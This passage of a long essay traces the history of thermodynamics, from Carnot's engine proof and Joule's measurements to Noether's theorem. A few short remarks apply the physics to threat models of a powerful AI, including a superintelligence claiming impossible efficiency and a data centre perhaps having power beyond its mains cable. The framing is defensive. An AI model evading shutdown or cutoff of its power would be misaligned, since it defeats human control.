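As Norton points out, the analogy worked partly because Lazare had chosen the wrong foundation for mechanics. Later physicists based their theory of gases on molecules that bounce without losing any energy, rather than on Lazare's hard bodies. But heat engines do waste the capacity to do work, so a theory of wasteful machines was a good guide to them. Norton thinks we cannot know whether Sadi would have found his theory without Lazare's example.

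### The proof

Carnot's argument requires two large bodies at fixed temperatures, a furnace and a colder body that he called the refrigerator. Between them he placed a cylinder of air with a piston, and took it through a cycle that physicists now name after him:

1. The cylinder touches the furnace. The air expands and pushes the piston out, while heat from the furnace keeps its temperature constant.
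2. The cylinder leaves the furnace. The air goes on expanding with no heat coming in, and it cools to the temperature of the refrigerator.
3. The cylinder touches the refrigerator. The piston moves back in and compresses the air, which gives off heat and stays at the lower temperature.
4. The cylinder leaves the refrigerator. Further compression warms the air to the temperature of the furnace and brings it back to its original volume.

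At the same volume, the air is hotter during expansion than during compression, so it presses harder. The engine therefore delivers more work than it consumes. Every step can also be reversed, because the air is never at a noticeably different temperature from whatever it touches. In reverse, the machine uses work to carry heat from the cold refrigerator to the hot furnace, much like a kitchen refrigerator moves heat from its cold interior to the warmer room.

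Carnot shared the usual view of his day that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. On this view, an engine gets work from heat flowing from a high temperature to a low one, as a waterwheel gets work from falling water, and it uses up none of the heat.

Suppose the reversible engine delivers 40 units of work when 100 units of heat descend through it, and a better engine delivers 50 units from the same descent. Forty of those 50 units could drive the first engine backwards, lifting all 100 units of heat back to the furnace. The furnace and the cold body would then be as they were, with 10 units of work left over. Repeating the process would give unlimited work from nothing, which is impossible, so the better engine cannot exist.

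Two reversible engines must also be equally efficient, because if either were more efficient it could drive the other backwards. This holds even if one uses air and the other alcohol vapour, so the maximum efficiency depends only on the two temperatures and not on the substance.

Carnot's proof uses only the heat that the hypothetical better engine takes in and the work it gives out, so he did not have to assume anything about its fluid, its moving parts or its inventor.

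The proof depends on the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, which Carnot defended in a footnote. He suspected that heat and electricity were some kind of motion, and so had to obey the laws of mechanics, which already ruled out perpetual motion. He added that every attempt to produce it had failed, including attempts with electric batteries, which always ran down. Part of his evidence was still a record of failed attempts, but that record covered many kinds of machine, and he needed it only to support the general principle, which the proof then applied to engines that nobody had built.

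### Replacing the theory of heat

An engine does use up some heat, and heat is not a fluid. By the late 1840s, James Joule's measurements had persuaded a growing number of physicists that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate. Carnot had reached the same conclusion before he died in 1832. In notes that his brother published in 1878, he abandoned caloric and estimated the conversion rate at about 13 percent below the modern value.

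The mistake had distorted one of the numbers in his book. He estimated that an ideal engine working between 1,000 °C and 0 °C could raise 3,920 cubic metres of water by one metre for each kilogram of coal. The correct limit is about 2,350 cubic metres, and his figure is about 30 percent more work than the coal has energy to supply. He could not have noticed this from the caloric theory, which held that all the heat remains after each degree of temperature drop and can do more work. His calculations for a drop of a single degree were much better, because an engine then turns only a tiny fraction of the heat into work. For steam at about 100 °C, he was within 3 percent of the modern value.

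The mistake also damaged the proof. If the heat that becomes work disappears as heat, the same two engines no longer produce Carnot's contradiction. The reversible engine now takes 100 units of heat from the furnace, turns 40 into work and passes 60 to the refrigerator. The better engine takes 100, turns 50 into work and passes on 50. When the better engine drives the reversible one backwards, the furnace again has no net loss of heat and 10 units of work are left over. But the refrigerator has lost 10 units of heat, which supplied that work, so energy is conserved.

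Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) in 1851 each restored the argument by adding a new premise. Thomson assumed in effect that no engine working in a cycle can turn heat from a single body wholly into work. The pair of engines does this with heat from the cold body, which makes it a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind. Clausius assumed instead that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. If the better engine is scaled down to deliver only the 40 units of work that the reversed engine needs, it takes 80 units of heat from the hot body, while the reversed engine returns 100. The only overall effect is that 20 units of heat have moved from the cold body to the hot one.

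Carnot had needed only the principle that work cannot come from nothing, which many people already accepted. Clausius and Thomson needed a second law of nature, independent of the conservation of energy, and their evidence for it at the time was general experience of how heat behaves. Physicists later gave the law a statistical foundation. Yet Carnot's conclusion survived almost unaltered, as did his method of using one engine to run another backwards. An argument that includes a false theory can still reach a true result if the steps that establish the result do not depend on that theory. Nobody could have been sure in 1824 that Carnot's argument was of this kind, and Carnot himself wrote that the theory of heat did not seem to be "of unquestionable solidity".

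### The formula

The proof shows that there is a maximum efficiency and that it depends only on the two temperatures. Finding the formula takes one more step. Let a reversible engine take heat Q₁ from a hot body and pass Q₂ to a warm one. A second reversible engine takes that Q₂ and passes Q₃ to a cold body. Together they make up one reversible engine between the hot body and the cold one, and

Q₃/Q₁ = (Q₂/Q₁) × (Q₃/Q₂)

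Each of these ratios can depend only on the two temperatures concerned. The temperature of the warm body appears in both factors on the right but not on the left, so it has to cancel. That happens only if each ratio is some quantity belonging to the colder body divided by the same quantity for the hotter one. Thomson took this quantity as the definition of absolute temperature, T. For any reversible engine, then, the heat given off divided by the heat taken in is T_c/T_h. The work is the difference between the two amounts of heat, so for every heat engine

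efficiency ≤ 1 − T_c/T_h

A steam engine of Watt's type took in steam at about 100 °C (373 K) and condensed it at about 40 °C (313 K). Carnot's limit on its efficiency was 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent. A modern coal-fired power station with steam at 600 °C (873 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K) has a limit of 1 − 303/873, or 65 percent. The table adds two more cases. Its last column covers all the energy in the fuel, including heat that escapes up the chimney without reaching the engine.

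| Engine | Hot side | Cold side | Ceiling | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good engine of Watt's type | 100 °C | 40 °C | 16% | about 3.5% |
| Cornish engine cited by Thomson | 140 °C | 30 °C | 27% | about 14% |
| Modern coal-fired station | 600 °C | 30 °C | 65% | about 47% |
| Best gas-fired stations | 1,600 °C | 30 °C | 84% | about 64% |

Efficiency rose about eighteenfold from the first row to the last. Engines went from reaching about a fifth of the ceiling to about three quarters of it, and the ceiling rose fivefold as engineers learned to build machines that could withstand greater heat. An observer in 1800 who knew the formula and took 16 percent as the limit on engines would have been badly wrong. The formula was right, but the 16 percent also depended on how hot the boilers of the day could make steam. Any bound that depends on a condition the other side can change carries the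 same risk.

To improve engines, Carnot recommended starting from the highest possible temperature, and he noted that air could be heated much further than steam without dangerous pressures. He also suggested using the heat twice, first in a hot-air engine and then to boil water for a steam engine. The best gas-fired power stations now do this, using the exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

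### An idealisation that contradicts itself

The proof depends on a reversible engine, but an engine that exchanges heat cannot be exactly reversible. Heat flows only when there is a difference in temperature, and that difference gives the flow a preferred direction. Norton (2016), in *The Impossible Process*, describes this as a paradox, since a reversible process must be in equilibrium at every moment to be able to go in either direction, but must be out of equilibrium to proceed.

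Physicists use many idealisations that do not exist, such as frictionless planes and weightless strings, but these are consistent with the laws of mechanics. The description of a reversible flow of heat is itself inconsistent. Norton objects to the common textbook claim that the process is infinitely slow, because a process slowed infinitely at every stage never gets past any stage. Slowness also does not make a process reversible. A balloon with a pinhole may take days to deflate, but no slight change in the outside pressure will reinflate it.

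Anything follows from a contradiction, so a sceptic might reasonably doubt a limit on engines derived from one. Norton answers by using the term "reversible process" for a family of real processes rather than a single process. Each process in the family is irreversible, but the differences of temperature and pressure become smaller and smaller from one to the next. The properties that textbooks give to a reversible process are limits that these processes approach but never reach.

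The proof then works with real machines. Suppose again that the reversible efficiency is 40 percent and that somebody has a 50 percent engine. No real machine can run the cycle backwards perfectly, but a good one might use 41 units of work, instead of 40, to deliver 100 units of heat to the furnace, taking the other 59 from the refrigerator. The 50 percent engine can supply those 41 units of work by taking 82 units of heat from the furnace and passing 41 to the refrigerator. Together, the two machines move 18 units of heat from cold to hot with no outside work, which Clausius's premise forbids. The same argument rules out any efficiency above 40 percent, however small the excess, because some real machine in the family comes close enough to the ideal.

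This version depends on the assumption that real processes can come as close to the ideal as one likes. Norton thinks the assumption is sound for machines of ordinary size but fails for machines the size of molecules. At that scale, random thermal motion would keep pushing a nearly balanced process back and forth, so a definite imbalance is needed to complete it. Limits on such machines require a statistical treatment.

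*Reversible Processes in Classical Thermodynamics* (2025) objects to Norton's proposal that reversible processes are approximations. It argues that mathematicians associate the word "approximation" with the approximately-equal sign, which does not belong in the equations of thermodynamics. The dispute is about what physicists should take their equations to describe, and engineers can rely on Carnot's limit whichever side is right.

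### Inventors who tried to beat the limit

Carnot printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense, according to Asimov Press, and it was largely ignored until the engineer Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834. Even after Clausius and Thomson had repaired the argument, some very able engineers either did not know it or did not believe it applied to their own machines.

John Ericsson, a Swedish engineer working in New York, had been developing his "caloric engine", which was driven by hot air, since the 1830s. Its main feature was a thick pad of wire mesh that he called a regenerator. Hot air leaving the cylinder warmed the mesh as it passed through, and the next charge of cold air picked up that heat on its way in. Ericsson believed that the same heat could do work over and over in this way, so that the fire would only have to replace small losses.

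The regenerator was a good idea, and Robert Stirling had used one in 1816, but it cannot do what Ericsson hoped. Air cools when it expands against a piston, and the fire has to replace the energy that has gone into work. The engine must also compress the air again, which gives off heat at the low temperature, and the mesh cannot return that heat to the hot side. A perfect regenerator would only bring the engine up to Carnot's limit. Ericsson's claim also fails under the old theory of heat. If heat does work by descending, then using it again means lifting it back up, which takes at least as much work as the descent provided.

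John Kitching and other New York merchants put up about half a million dollars for a ship, the *Ericsson*, to demonstrate the engine. It had four working cylinders, each 14 feet across, and made a trial trip for the press in January 1853. Newspapers announced the end of the age of steam. The Secretary of the Navy, John P. Kennedy, wanted Congress to pay for a caloric warship, but it did not. The engines were weak for their size, and the ship was slow. It sank in a squall off New Jersey in April 1854, and after raising it, the owners fitted ordinary steam engines.

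Ericsson was a capable engineer. He later designed the *Monitor*, the ironclad warship of the American Civil War, and he sold thousands of small caloric engines to people who wanted to run a pump or a printing press without the danger of a boiler explosion. These engines were useful even though their efficiencies were well below Carnot's limit. But Ericsson mistakenly thought that a clever arrangement of parts had freed him from that limit.

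John Gamgee's engine would have violated Carnot's limit more directly. In 1881 Gamgee, a British veterinary surgeon who had become an expert on refrigeration, offered the US Navy an engine that would need no fuel. Liquid ammonia boils at −33 °C at atmospheric pressure, so the warmth of the surroundings is enough to boil it, and at 0 °C its vapour reaches a pressure of about four atmospheres. Gamgee planned to let the vapour drive a piston, and expected that it would cool as it expanded, turn back into liquid, and return to the boiler. He named the engine the zeromotor because it was to run at 0 °C.

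The scheme was attractive to a navy because its ships would no longer depend on coal. Benjamin Isherwood, who had run the Navy's steam engineering during the Civil War and published large volumes of experiments on engines, examined the scheme and recommended it. According to popular accounts, President James Garfield also admired it.

The zeromotor does not violate conservation of energy, which probably helped it convince people. It fails because too little of the ammonia vapour turns back into liquid. When the vapour expands from 0 °C to atmospheric pressure, it cools to −33 °C, but only about a tenth of it condenses. The rest can condense only by giving off heat to something even colder, and a ship at sea has nothing that cold. Gamgee could compress the vapour instead, but that would take at least as much work as the engine had produced. The engine never completed a cycle, and the Navy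 did not adopt it.

An ammonia engine works if it has somewhere cold enough to release its heat, a requirement Gamgee's supporters had overlooked. Experimental power plants in Hawaii have boiled ammonia with warm surface seawater and condensed it with cold deep water. With surface water at 25 °C and deep water at 5 °C, Carnot's limit on efficiency is 1 − 278/298, a little under 7 percent, and the pumps use much of the power the plant produces.

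Isherwood knew far more about real steam engines than most of the people who could have corrected him just by asking where the engine gave off its heat.

### Testing the limit

Carnot's argument leads to numerical predictions, so people could test it without building and measuring every engine. Carnot made the first attempts himself. If the substance does not matter, calculations from the measured properties of different substances should give the same work for the same heat and temperatures. For 1,000 units of heat descending one degree at about 78 °C, he got 1.230 units of work from alcohol vapour and 1.212 from steam. Near the freezing point of water, air and steam differed by about 8 percent, which he put down to poor data. He said the law needed further tests before anyone could consider it beyond doubt.

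A more striking test came from ice. Water expands when it freezes, with enough force to burst pipes. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, saw that this seemed to allow an engine that needed no difference in temperature. Water at 0 °C in a cylinder would freeze and lift a heavy weight. The weight would then be removed, and the ice would melt again at 0 °C. Each cycle would deliver work, even though heat entered and left at a single temperature. By Carnot's argument this cannot happen. James Thomson concluded that water under pressure must freeze at a slightly lower temperature, so the engine would need a colder body.

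Nobody had observed such an effect. He calculated that it should be 0.0075 °C for each additional atmosphere of pressure. William then built a very sensitive thermometer and measured the effect. At 16.8 atmospheres the predicted drop was 0.126 °C, and he found 0.129 °C.

The ice experiment is good evidence for the principle behind the limit because it had nothing to do with steam engines. If the principle had been false, there would have been no reason for the freezing point of water to change at all, let alone by the predicted amount. Physicists and chemists have since derived many more predictions from the principle, about boiling points, batteries and chemical reactions, and any of them could have proved it wrong. Anyone who hopes to beat Carnot's limit today has to explain why all of those predictions were correct.

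The proof also shows that anyone with an engine even slightly more efficient than Carnot's limit allows could couple it to a good reversible engine and draw work from the heat of the air or the sea indefinitely. A superintelligent designer who claimed a modest improvement on the limit would therefore be claiming a source of unlimited power, and engineers could judge the claim without understanding the design.

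## Measurement: how energy conservation was established

An engineer could not use Carnot's premise that nobody can get work from nothing to calculate how much heat a given amount of work should produce. Under the caloric theory, work did not turn into heat at all. In the 1840s several people replaced this prohibition with a quantitative law under which a fixed amount of heat appears whenever a given amount of work disappears.

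### Mayer's estimate

Julius Robert Mayer was a German physician who served on a Dutch ship bound for Java. When he bled patients there, their venous blood was unusually red. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach recounts Mayer's reasoning in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy* (1894). Bodies in a warm climate lose less heat and so burn less food, which leaves more oxygen in the blood. Food also has to supply the work that muscles do, so Mayer concluded that heat and work must be exchangeable.

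Mayer, in *Remarks on the Forces of Inorganic Nature* (1842), argued from the principle that a cause equals its effect. When two metal plates rub together, motion disappears and heat appears. Either the motion has turned into heat, or it has vanished without an effect and the heat has appeared without a cause. Mayer preferred the first explanation. A reader who did not accept the principle had no reason to agree, but Mayer also asked something experiments could answer, which was how far a weight must fall to produce enough heat to warm an equal weight of water by 1 °C. His answer was about 365 metres.

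He described the calculation in a single sentence, but it is easy to reconstruct with modern figures. A kilocalorie is the heat that warms a kilogram of water by 1 °C. Warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes 0.1714 kilocalories in a rigid container, and 0.2400 if the air is free to expand. The expanding air has to push back the atmosphere, which takes as much work as lifting a kilogram 29.3 metres. If the extra 0.0686 kilocalories of heat became that work, then one kilocalorie can lift a kilogram

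29.3 / 0.0686 ≈ 427 metres

which is the modern value. Mayer's answer was 14 percent too low, mostly because the accepted figure for the heat capacity of air was too high. His method was sound.

Mayer's method assumes that air absorbs no heat when it expands without doing work, an assumption his paper did not discuss. The English experimenter James Joule tested this in 1845 by letting compressed air expand from one vessel into another, with both in a water bath. The air did no work on its surroundings, and the temperature of the water did not change.

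### Joule's experiments

Joule came from a family of brewers near Manchester and did most of his experiments in the cellar of his house. He measured work in foot-pounds and heat in units based on water. One foot-pound is the work needed to lift one pound by one foot, and one unit of heat warms a pound of water by 1 °F. The modern value for one unit of heat is 778 foot-pounds of work.

Joule began by generating electric currents and measuring how much they heated their surroundings. Young (2015) reports in *Heat, work and subtle fluids* that the results ranged from 587 to 1,040 foot-pounds. A spread that wide would not have persuaded a neutral reader, but Joule was already confident that he was measuring a constant of nature, partly because he believed that only God could destroy the "grand agents of nature".

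He then tried other ways of producing heat:

| Published | Method | Foot-pounds per unit of heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Electric currents from a generator | 838 (average) |
| 1843 | Forcing water through narrow tubes | 770 |
| 1845 | Compressing air and letting it expand | 760 to 820 |
| 1845 | First paddle-wheel, in water | 890 |
| 1847 | Improved paddle-wheel, in water, sperm oil and mercury | 781 to 788 |
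| 1850 | Paddle-wheel in water | 772.7 |
| 1850 | Paddle-wheel in mercury | 772.8 and 775.4 |
| 1850 | Cast iron rubbing on cast iron | 776.0 and 773.9 |

In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1845), Joule averaged his results for electricity, air and water and found that it took 817 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He invited readers who lived near a waterfall to check this figure. If he was right, the water of Niagara should be about a fifth of a degree warmer after falling 160 feet.

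Joule's 1850 paper "On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat" describes the most careful version of his paddle-wheel experiment. Two lead weights of about 29 pounds each hung from strings that turned a brass paddle-wheel in a copper vessel of water. Fixed vanes kept the water from swirling round with the paddles. The weights fell about 63 inches to the floor, and Joule wound them up and released them 20 times in 35 minutes. The falling weights did about 6,100 foot-pounds of work in total, which warmed the water by little more than half a degree Fahrenheit.

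The temperature rise was so small that stray heat could easily have spoiled the result. Joule put a wooden screen between the apparatus and his body. He matched every run with one of the same length in which the paddle was at rest, to measure how much the cellar air heated or cooled the water. He also allowed for friction in the pulleys and for the speed at which the weights struck the floor. The cast-iron experiments were noisy, so he estimated the work needed to make a cello string sound as loud, and subtracted 50 foot-pounds from 6,041.

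Joule's final figure of 772 foot-pounds is less than 1 percent below the modern one, although he thought it was probably a little too high because some of the work had escaped as sound and vibration. Osborne Reynolds and W. H. Moorby came closer in 1897, with 776.94. They used a steam engine and a water brake to heat water from freezing to boiling.

The agreement between the methods was better evidence than any single figure. According to the caloric theory, friction produced heat by releasing a fluid already in the materials. Iron, water, mercury and air differ in almost every other property, so there was no reason to expect them all to release the same amount for the same work. An error peculiar to one apparatus, such as a badly calibrated pulley, would not have affected the electrical experiments. A single exchange rate also allows heat and work to be added into one total. If the rate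 depended on the method, the total would too, and it would not stay constant.

The Royal Society rejected two of Joule's earlier papers and accepted the 1850 paper only after he removed one of its three conclusions, that friction converts work into heat. Young identifies the anonymous referee as Michael Faraday, the leading experimenter of the day. Faraday accepted Joule's measurements, which showed that a fixed amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, but he objected that this does not show that heat can turn back into work.

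Faraday was logically right about the paddle-wheel, which cannot run backwards and lift the weights by cooling the water. Joule's experiments with air answer the objection better. Air cooled when it expanded against pressure and did work, and in 1845 Joule calculated 795 foot-pounds of work for each unit of heat that disappeared. The ratio of work to heat was therefore about the same in both directions, within the accuracy of his measurements.

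### Helmholtz's argument

In July 1847 Hermann Helmholtz, a 25-year-old Prussian army doctor, read a paper to the Physical Society of Berlin that put the law into general mathematical form. *On the Conservation of Force* offered two starting points and argued that they were equivalent. One was that no combination of natural bodies can produce unlimited work. The other was that all forces in nature are central, which means that particles attract or repel each other along the line joining them, with a strength that depends only on the distance between them.

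He began by assuming that no machine can produce unlimited work from nothing. When bodies move from one arrangement to another under the forces between them, they can gain speed that could be used to do work. Returning them to the first arrangement takes work. If going out by one route yielded 10 units of work and coming back by another took only 8, a machine could repeat the cycle and gain 2 units each time. Since that is impossible, the work must be the same for every route between the same two arrangements.

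It follows that the square of a body's speed depends only on its position relative to the other bodies. Helmholtz inferred that the force on the body does too. With just two particles, only the distance between them can matter, so the force must be central.

For a central force he then showed that

½mQ² − ½mq² = −∫ φ dr

where m is the mass of a particle, q is its speed at distance r, Q is its speed at a larger distance R, φ is the attraction, and the integral runs from r to R. The left side is the change in what physicists now call kinetic energy, the energy of motion. The right side is minus the change in potential energy, the energy that bodies have because of their positions. A particle moving away from whatever attracts it slows down, and its potential energy rises by exactly as much as its kinetic energy falls. Adding up all the pairs of particles in a system gives a total that never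 changes. Helmholtz went on to apply the principle to heat, electricity and magnetism, and to compare the results with known measurements.

Helmholtz was wrong that energy conservation requires central forces, though such forces are enough to guarantee it. A force that always acts at right angles to a body's motion changes the body's direction but not its speed, so it does no work. The magnetic force on a moving electric charge acts this way, leaving the total energy unchanged even though it depends on the charge's velocity and is not central. The conservation law still held after physicists gave up Helmholtz's picture of nature, much as Carnot's limit still held after they gave up caloric.

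*The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (2016) notes that Helmholtz insisted the law was a generalization from experience, not a truth of pure reason. Caneva (2019), in *Helmholtz, the conservation of force and the conservation of vis viva*, finds that he wanted an argument that would rule out both perpetual-motion machines and a "vital force", a special power that many physiologists believed was at work in living things.

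### Did several people discover the same thing?

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that energy conservation was a case of simultaneous discovery. He named twelve pioneers who had each grasped essential parts of the idea. Four of them (Mayer, Joule, Helmholtz and the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding) had combined a general statement with numbers. Kuhn thought three things had prepared the way: the discovery of many processes that turn one kind of effect into another, such as electricity into magnetism; a widespread interest in engines; and *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophical school that looked for a single force underlying all nature.

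*Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) describes how later historians have undermined the claim that twelve people reached the law of energy conservation independently, which would have been some evidence for the law. Yehuda Elkana objected that the supposed discoverers were working on different problems and got different results. Kenneth Caneva showed that Colding had no concept of energy. Peter Heimann found that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late 18th century, so these processes cannot explain why the law appeared in the 1840s. Historians have also failed to connect any of the important contributors closely with *Naturphilosophie*.

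Katzir adds that scientists were using the idea before anybody had stated it properly. From the late 1810s, researchers on light, electricity and animal heat got new results by arguing that power cannot come from nothing. The debate continues. *Kuhn Revisited*, a talk at a history of science conference in July 2026, expanded the list of pioneers to 20.

The twelve pioneers shared some background, including Leibniz's mv² and a distrust of perpetual motion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent discoveries would be. But their measurements were much more independent than their ideas. Mayer used other people's data on the heat capacity of air, while Joule measured the heat produced by stirring water, so neither man's mistakes could have affected the other's figure for the mechanical equivalent of heat.

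### The ban and the law

Textbooks usually present the impossibility of a perpetual-motion machine of the first kind as a consequence of energy conservation. Mach thought this reversed the true order. He pointed out that the impossibility of perpetual motion had guided the study of mechanics for more than two centuries before anyone stated the conservation law.

Besides Stevin's chain of spheres, one of his examples was a pendulum experiment that Galileo proposed. A lead ball on a thread swings down from one side and rises almost to its starting height on the other. If a nail in the wall catches the thread halfway, the ball swings up in a tighter arc but still rises to the same height. In the 1670s Christiaan Huygens generalized this to any number of connected weights, whose common centre of gravity can never rise above its starting point by itself. He remarked that inventors of perpetual-motion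 machines would see their mistake if they understood this principle.

Many physicists of Mach's time believed that every physical process was the motion of atoms, and so derived the ban on perpetual motion from the laws of mechanics. Mach replied that people had been convinced perpetual motion was impossible long before they had those laws, and had used that conviction to find them. In his history of mechanics, he traced such convictions to everyday experience that people accumulate without trying. Everyone has handled thousands of heavy objects and never seen one move uphill unaided.

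Mach was right about the history, but the ban on perpetual motion forbids only creating energy, while the conservation law also forbids destroying it. If friction destroyed energy, perpetual motion would still be impossible, but energy would not be conserved. For reversible processes the two claims are equivalent, because a process that destroyed energy would create it when run backwards. Friction is irreversible, so someone had to measure whether the missing work reappeared as heat, and Joule did.

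Planners building a threat model mostly need the half of the law that says energy can't be created, since they want to know whether an AI could get energy from nowhere. The other half, that energy can't be destroyed, makes the first easier to trust because it leads to far more predictions. Each time a chemist or engineer draws up an energy balance and it comes out even, that is more evidence for the law.

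### When physicists doubted the law

Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, was twice willing to give up exact conservation of energy. The first time, he was trying to explain light without photons, or light quanta, the particles of light that Albert Einstein had proposed in 1905. Arthur Compton had found that X-rays have a lower frequency after they scatter off electrons, as if each X-ray were a particle that gave some of its energy to the electron it hit. Bohr did not believe in photons, and in 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published a theory that kept light as a wave but conserved energy only on average. In a single collision, an electron could gain energy that nothing else had lost. *Rejection of the Light Quantum* reports that Slater had wanted photons in the theory but Bohr and Kramers overruled him.

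Joule's measurements did not contradict this. His thermometer recorded the average effect of about 10²⁶ water molecules, so it would have given the same readings if the law had held only on average.

Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger devised a direct test. On the photon theory, each scattered X-ray leaves at the same moment as the electron it has struck. On Bohr's theory, the two events are independent, so they should coincide only by chance. Bothe and Geiger used one counter for the electrons and another for the X-rays, and looked for signals within a thousandth of a second of each other. They estimated that, if Bohr were right, the chance of seeing so many coincidences was 1 in 400,000 (*Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi*, 2011). Compton and Alfred Simon then used a cloud chamber, in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and found that energy and momentum balanced in individual collisions.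 Bohr withdrew his theory in 1925.

The episode extended the evidence for the law from large quantities of matter to single events. Even if Bohr had been right, his theory would not have helped inventors of perpetual-motion machines, because an engine involves so many particles that only the average matters.

His second doubt had better grounds. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus turns into a different one and emits an electron. The nuclei before and after have definite energies, so every electron should come out with the same energy, equal to the difference. Instead, the electrons emerge with any energy from almost zero up to a maximum. Possibly they all started with the maximum and lost some of it on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by enclosing a radioactive source in a calorimeter, which would capture any lost energy as heat. The heat came to about 0.35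 million electronvolts per decay. This matched the electrons' average energy, but the maximum was about 1.05 million, so two thirds of the expected energy was missing.

Bohr suggested that energy conservation might fail inside the nucleus. In a letter of December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that each decay also releases a light, electrically neutral particle that passes through the calorimeter. He called this a desperate remedy. Enrico Fermi later named the particle the neutrino and developed a successful theory of beta decay based on it.

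Pauli invented an invisible particle to account for the missing energy, much as 's Gravesande had supposed that some unknown force drove Bessler's wheel. But Pauli's particle had consequences that people could check. Without such checks, physicists could invent a particle whenever energy went missing, and no experiment could ever count against the law. The particle and the electron had to share the available energy, so the electrons should have a sharp maximum energy equal to the energy difference between the nuclei. Ellis and Nevill Mott argued in 1933 that they did. If energy balanced only on average, there would be no obvious reason for a maximum at that point. Bohr gave up his objection in 1936.

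Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) in 1956, beside a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. Very occasionally, an antineutrino hits a proton and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. The positron produces a pair of gamma rays almost at once, and the neutron produces more a few microseconds later when another nucleus captures it. Cowan and Reines saw this double signal about three times an hour, and the rate depended on whether the reactor was running.

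### Noether's theorem and the expanding universe

By then physicists could also explain why energy is conserved. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a system's laws gives rise to a conserved quantity, provided the laws can be written in a certain standard form. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. Energy is conserved if the laws stay the same over time, just as momentum is conserved if they are the same everywhere.

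If gravity were 1 percent weaker on Mondays, a reservoir owner could pump water uphill every Monday, let it run down through a turbine on Tuesday, and get back about 1 percent more energy than the pumping used. Energy would not be conserved, because the strength of gravity would depend on the date.

The mathematics for a single particle is short. Its energy is E = ½mv² + V, where v is its speed and V is its potential energy, which may depend on both position and time. As the particle moves, the force turns potential energy into kinetic energy at exactly the rate needed to keep the sum constant. The only change left over is

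dE/dt = ∂V/∂t

where the right side is the rate at which V changes at a fixed position. If the potential energy at each place never changes, the right side is zero and E stays the same.

Noether's theorem therefore limits where the law applies. Einstein's general theory of relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and this curvature can change. The universe is expanding, so on the largest scale the past differs from the future. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) explains that energy is still conserved at every point and in every interaction, but that nobody can define a constant total energy for the whole universe. The oldest light we can see has stretched with space to about 1,100 times its original wavelength, and each photon has lost energy in the same proportion without any other object gaining it.

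Physicists disagree about how to describe this. *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics* (2019) argues that the actual universe lacks the symmetry that energy conservation requires, so we have no reason to expect exact conservation overall. *Progress and Gravity* (2019) replies that general relativity has infinitely many conserved energies, and that it is a mistake to demand a single one.

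The exception is far too small to help anyone build an engine on Earth. Space expands by about 7 percent in a billion years, and objects held together by gravity or chemical bonds, such as the solar system or a turbine, do not expand with it. The cosmologist Edward Harrison calculated in 1995 that attaching strings to very distant bodies could in principle extract work from the expansion. A threat model for the next few centuries can omit this exception.

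Planners are more likely to go wrong by overlooking an energy source. In 1862 William Thomson used energy conservation to estimate how long the Sun could have been shining. The best source anyone knew of was gravity, which heats the Sun's material as it falls inwards, and he concluded that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. The law was correct, but nobody in 1862 knew about nuclear fusion, although Thomson did allow for sources "now unknown to us". Similarly, energy conservation means that a data centre with no energy supply will stop, but cutting the mains cable may not remove every supply.

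### Newman's energy machine

Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a US patent in 1979 on a motor that he said gave out more energy than its batteries supplied. He denied that it was a perpetual-motion machine. He said the extra energy came from the copper in its large coil, which slowly turned into energy as Einstein's E = mc² allows. The Patent Office rejected the application as a perpetual-motion machine, and Newman sued.

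Engineers and scientists who had seen the motor vouched for it, and a court-appointed expert who reviewed the case thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. The judge was not satisfied and asked for a test by the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory.

The law of energy conservation made Newman's claim so unlikely that testimony was not enough, since the witnesses were far more likely to be mistaken than to have seen a new source of energy in copper wire. Such mistakes are easy to make with a motor like Newman's, which draws current in short, sharp pulses that ordinary meters can measure inaccurately. Because of the law, the testers also only had to compare the electrical power going into the machine with the power coming out, without following Newman's theory of electricity or finding the flaw in it.

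The Bureau reported in June 1986 that the output was not greater than the input. If it had been greater, it would have been sensible to look for a hidden source of energy, perhaps by weighing the copper, before doubting conservation. Newman did not get his patent, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1989.

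## Derivation from a deeper theory: the second law and Maxwell's demon

Clausius and Thomson repaired Carnot's proof with premises from experience, such as the observation that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Over the next half-century, physicists derived these premises from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules.

A derivation makes a law more credible, because the evidence for the deeper theory then supports the law as well. It can also show how large the exceptions are. But the law then depends on whatever the derivation assumes, and it may turn out to hold only on average, as the second law did. According to Stephen Wolfram's *How Did We Get Here?*, physicists of the late 1800s began to treat the second law as almost mathematically proven, although the mathematics still had gaps.

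### Entropy as a count of arrangements

Clausius expressed the law in terms of a quantity he named entropy in 1865. A body at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it receives heat Q, and loses Q/T when it gives off heat Q. If 1,200 joules of heat flow from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, the first loses 3 joules per kelvin and the second gains 4, so the total rises by 1. Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. An engine that turned heat from a single body wholly into work would break the law, because the body would lose entropy and nothing else would gain any.

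Ludwig Boltzmann explained in the 1870s what entropy measures. We can observe the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, but a vast number of different arrangements of its molecules would look the same to us. In modern notation, Boltzmann's entropy is

S = k ln W

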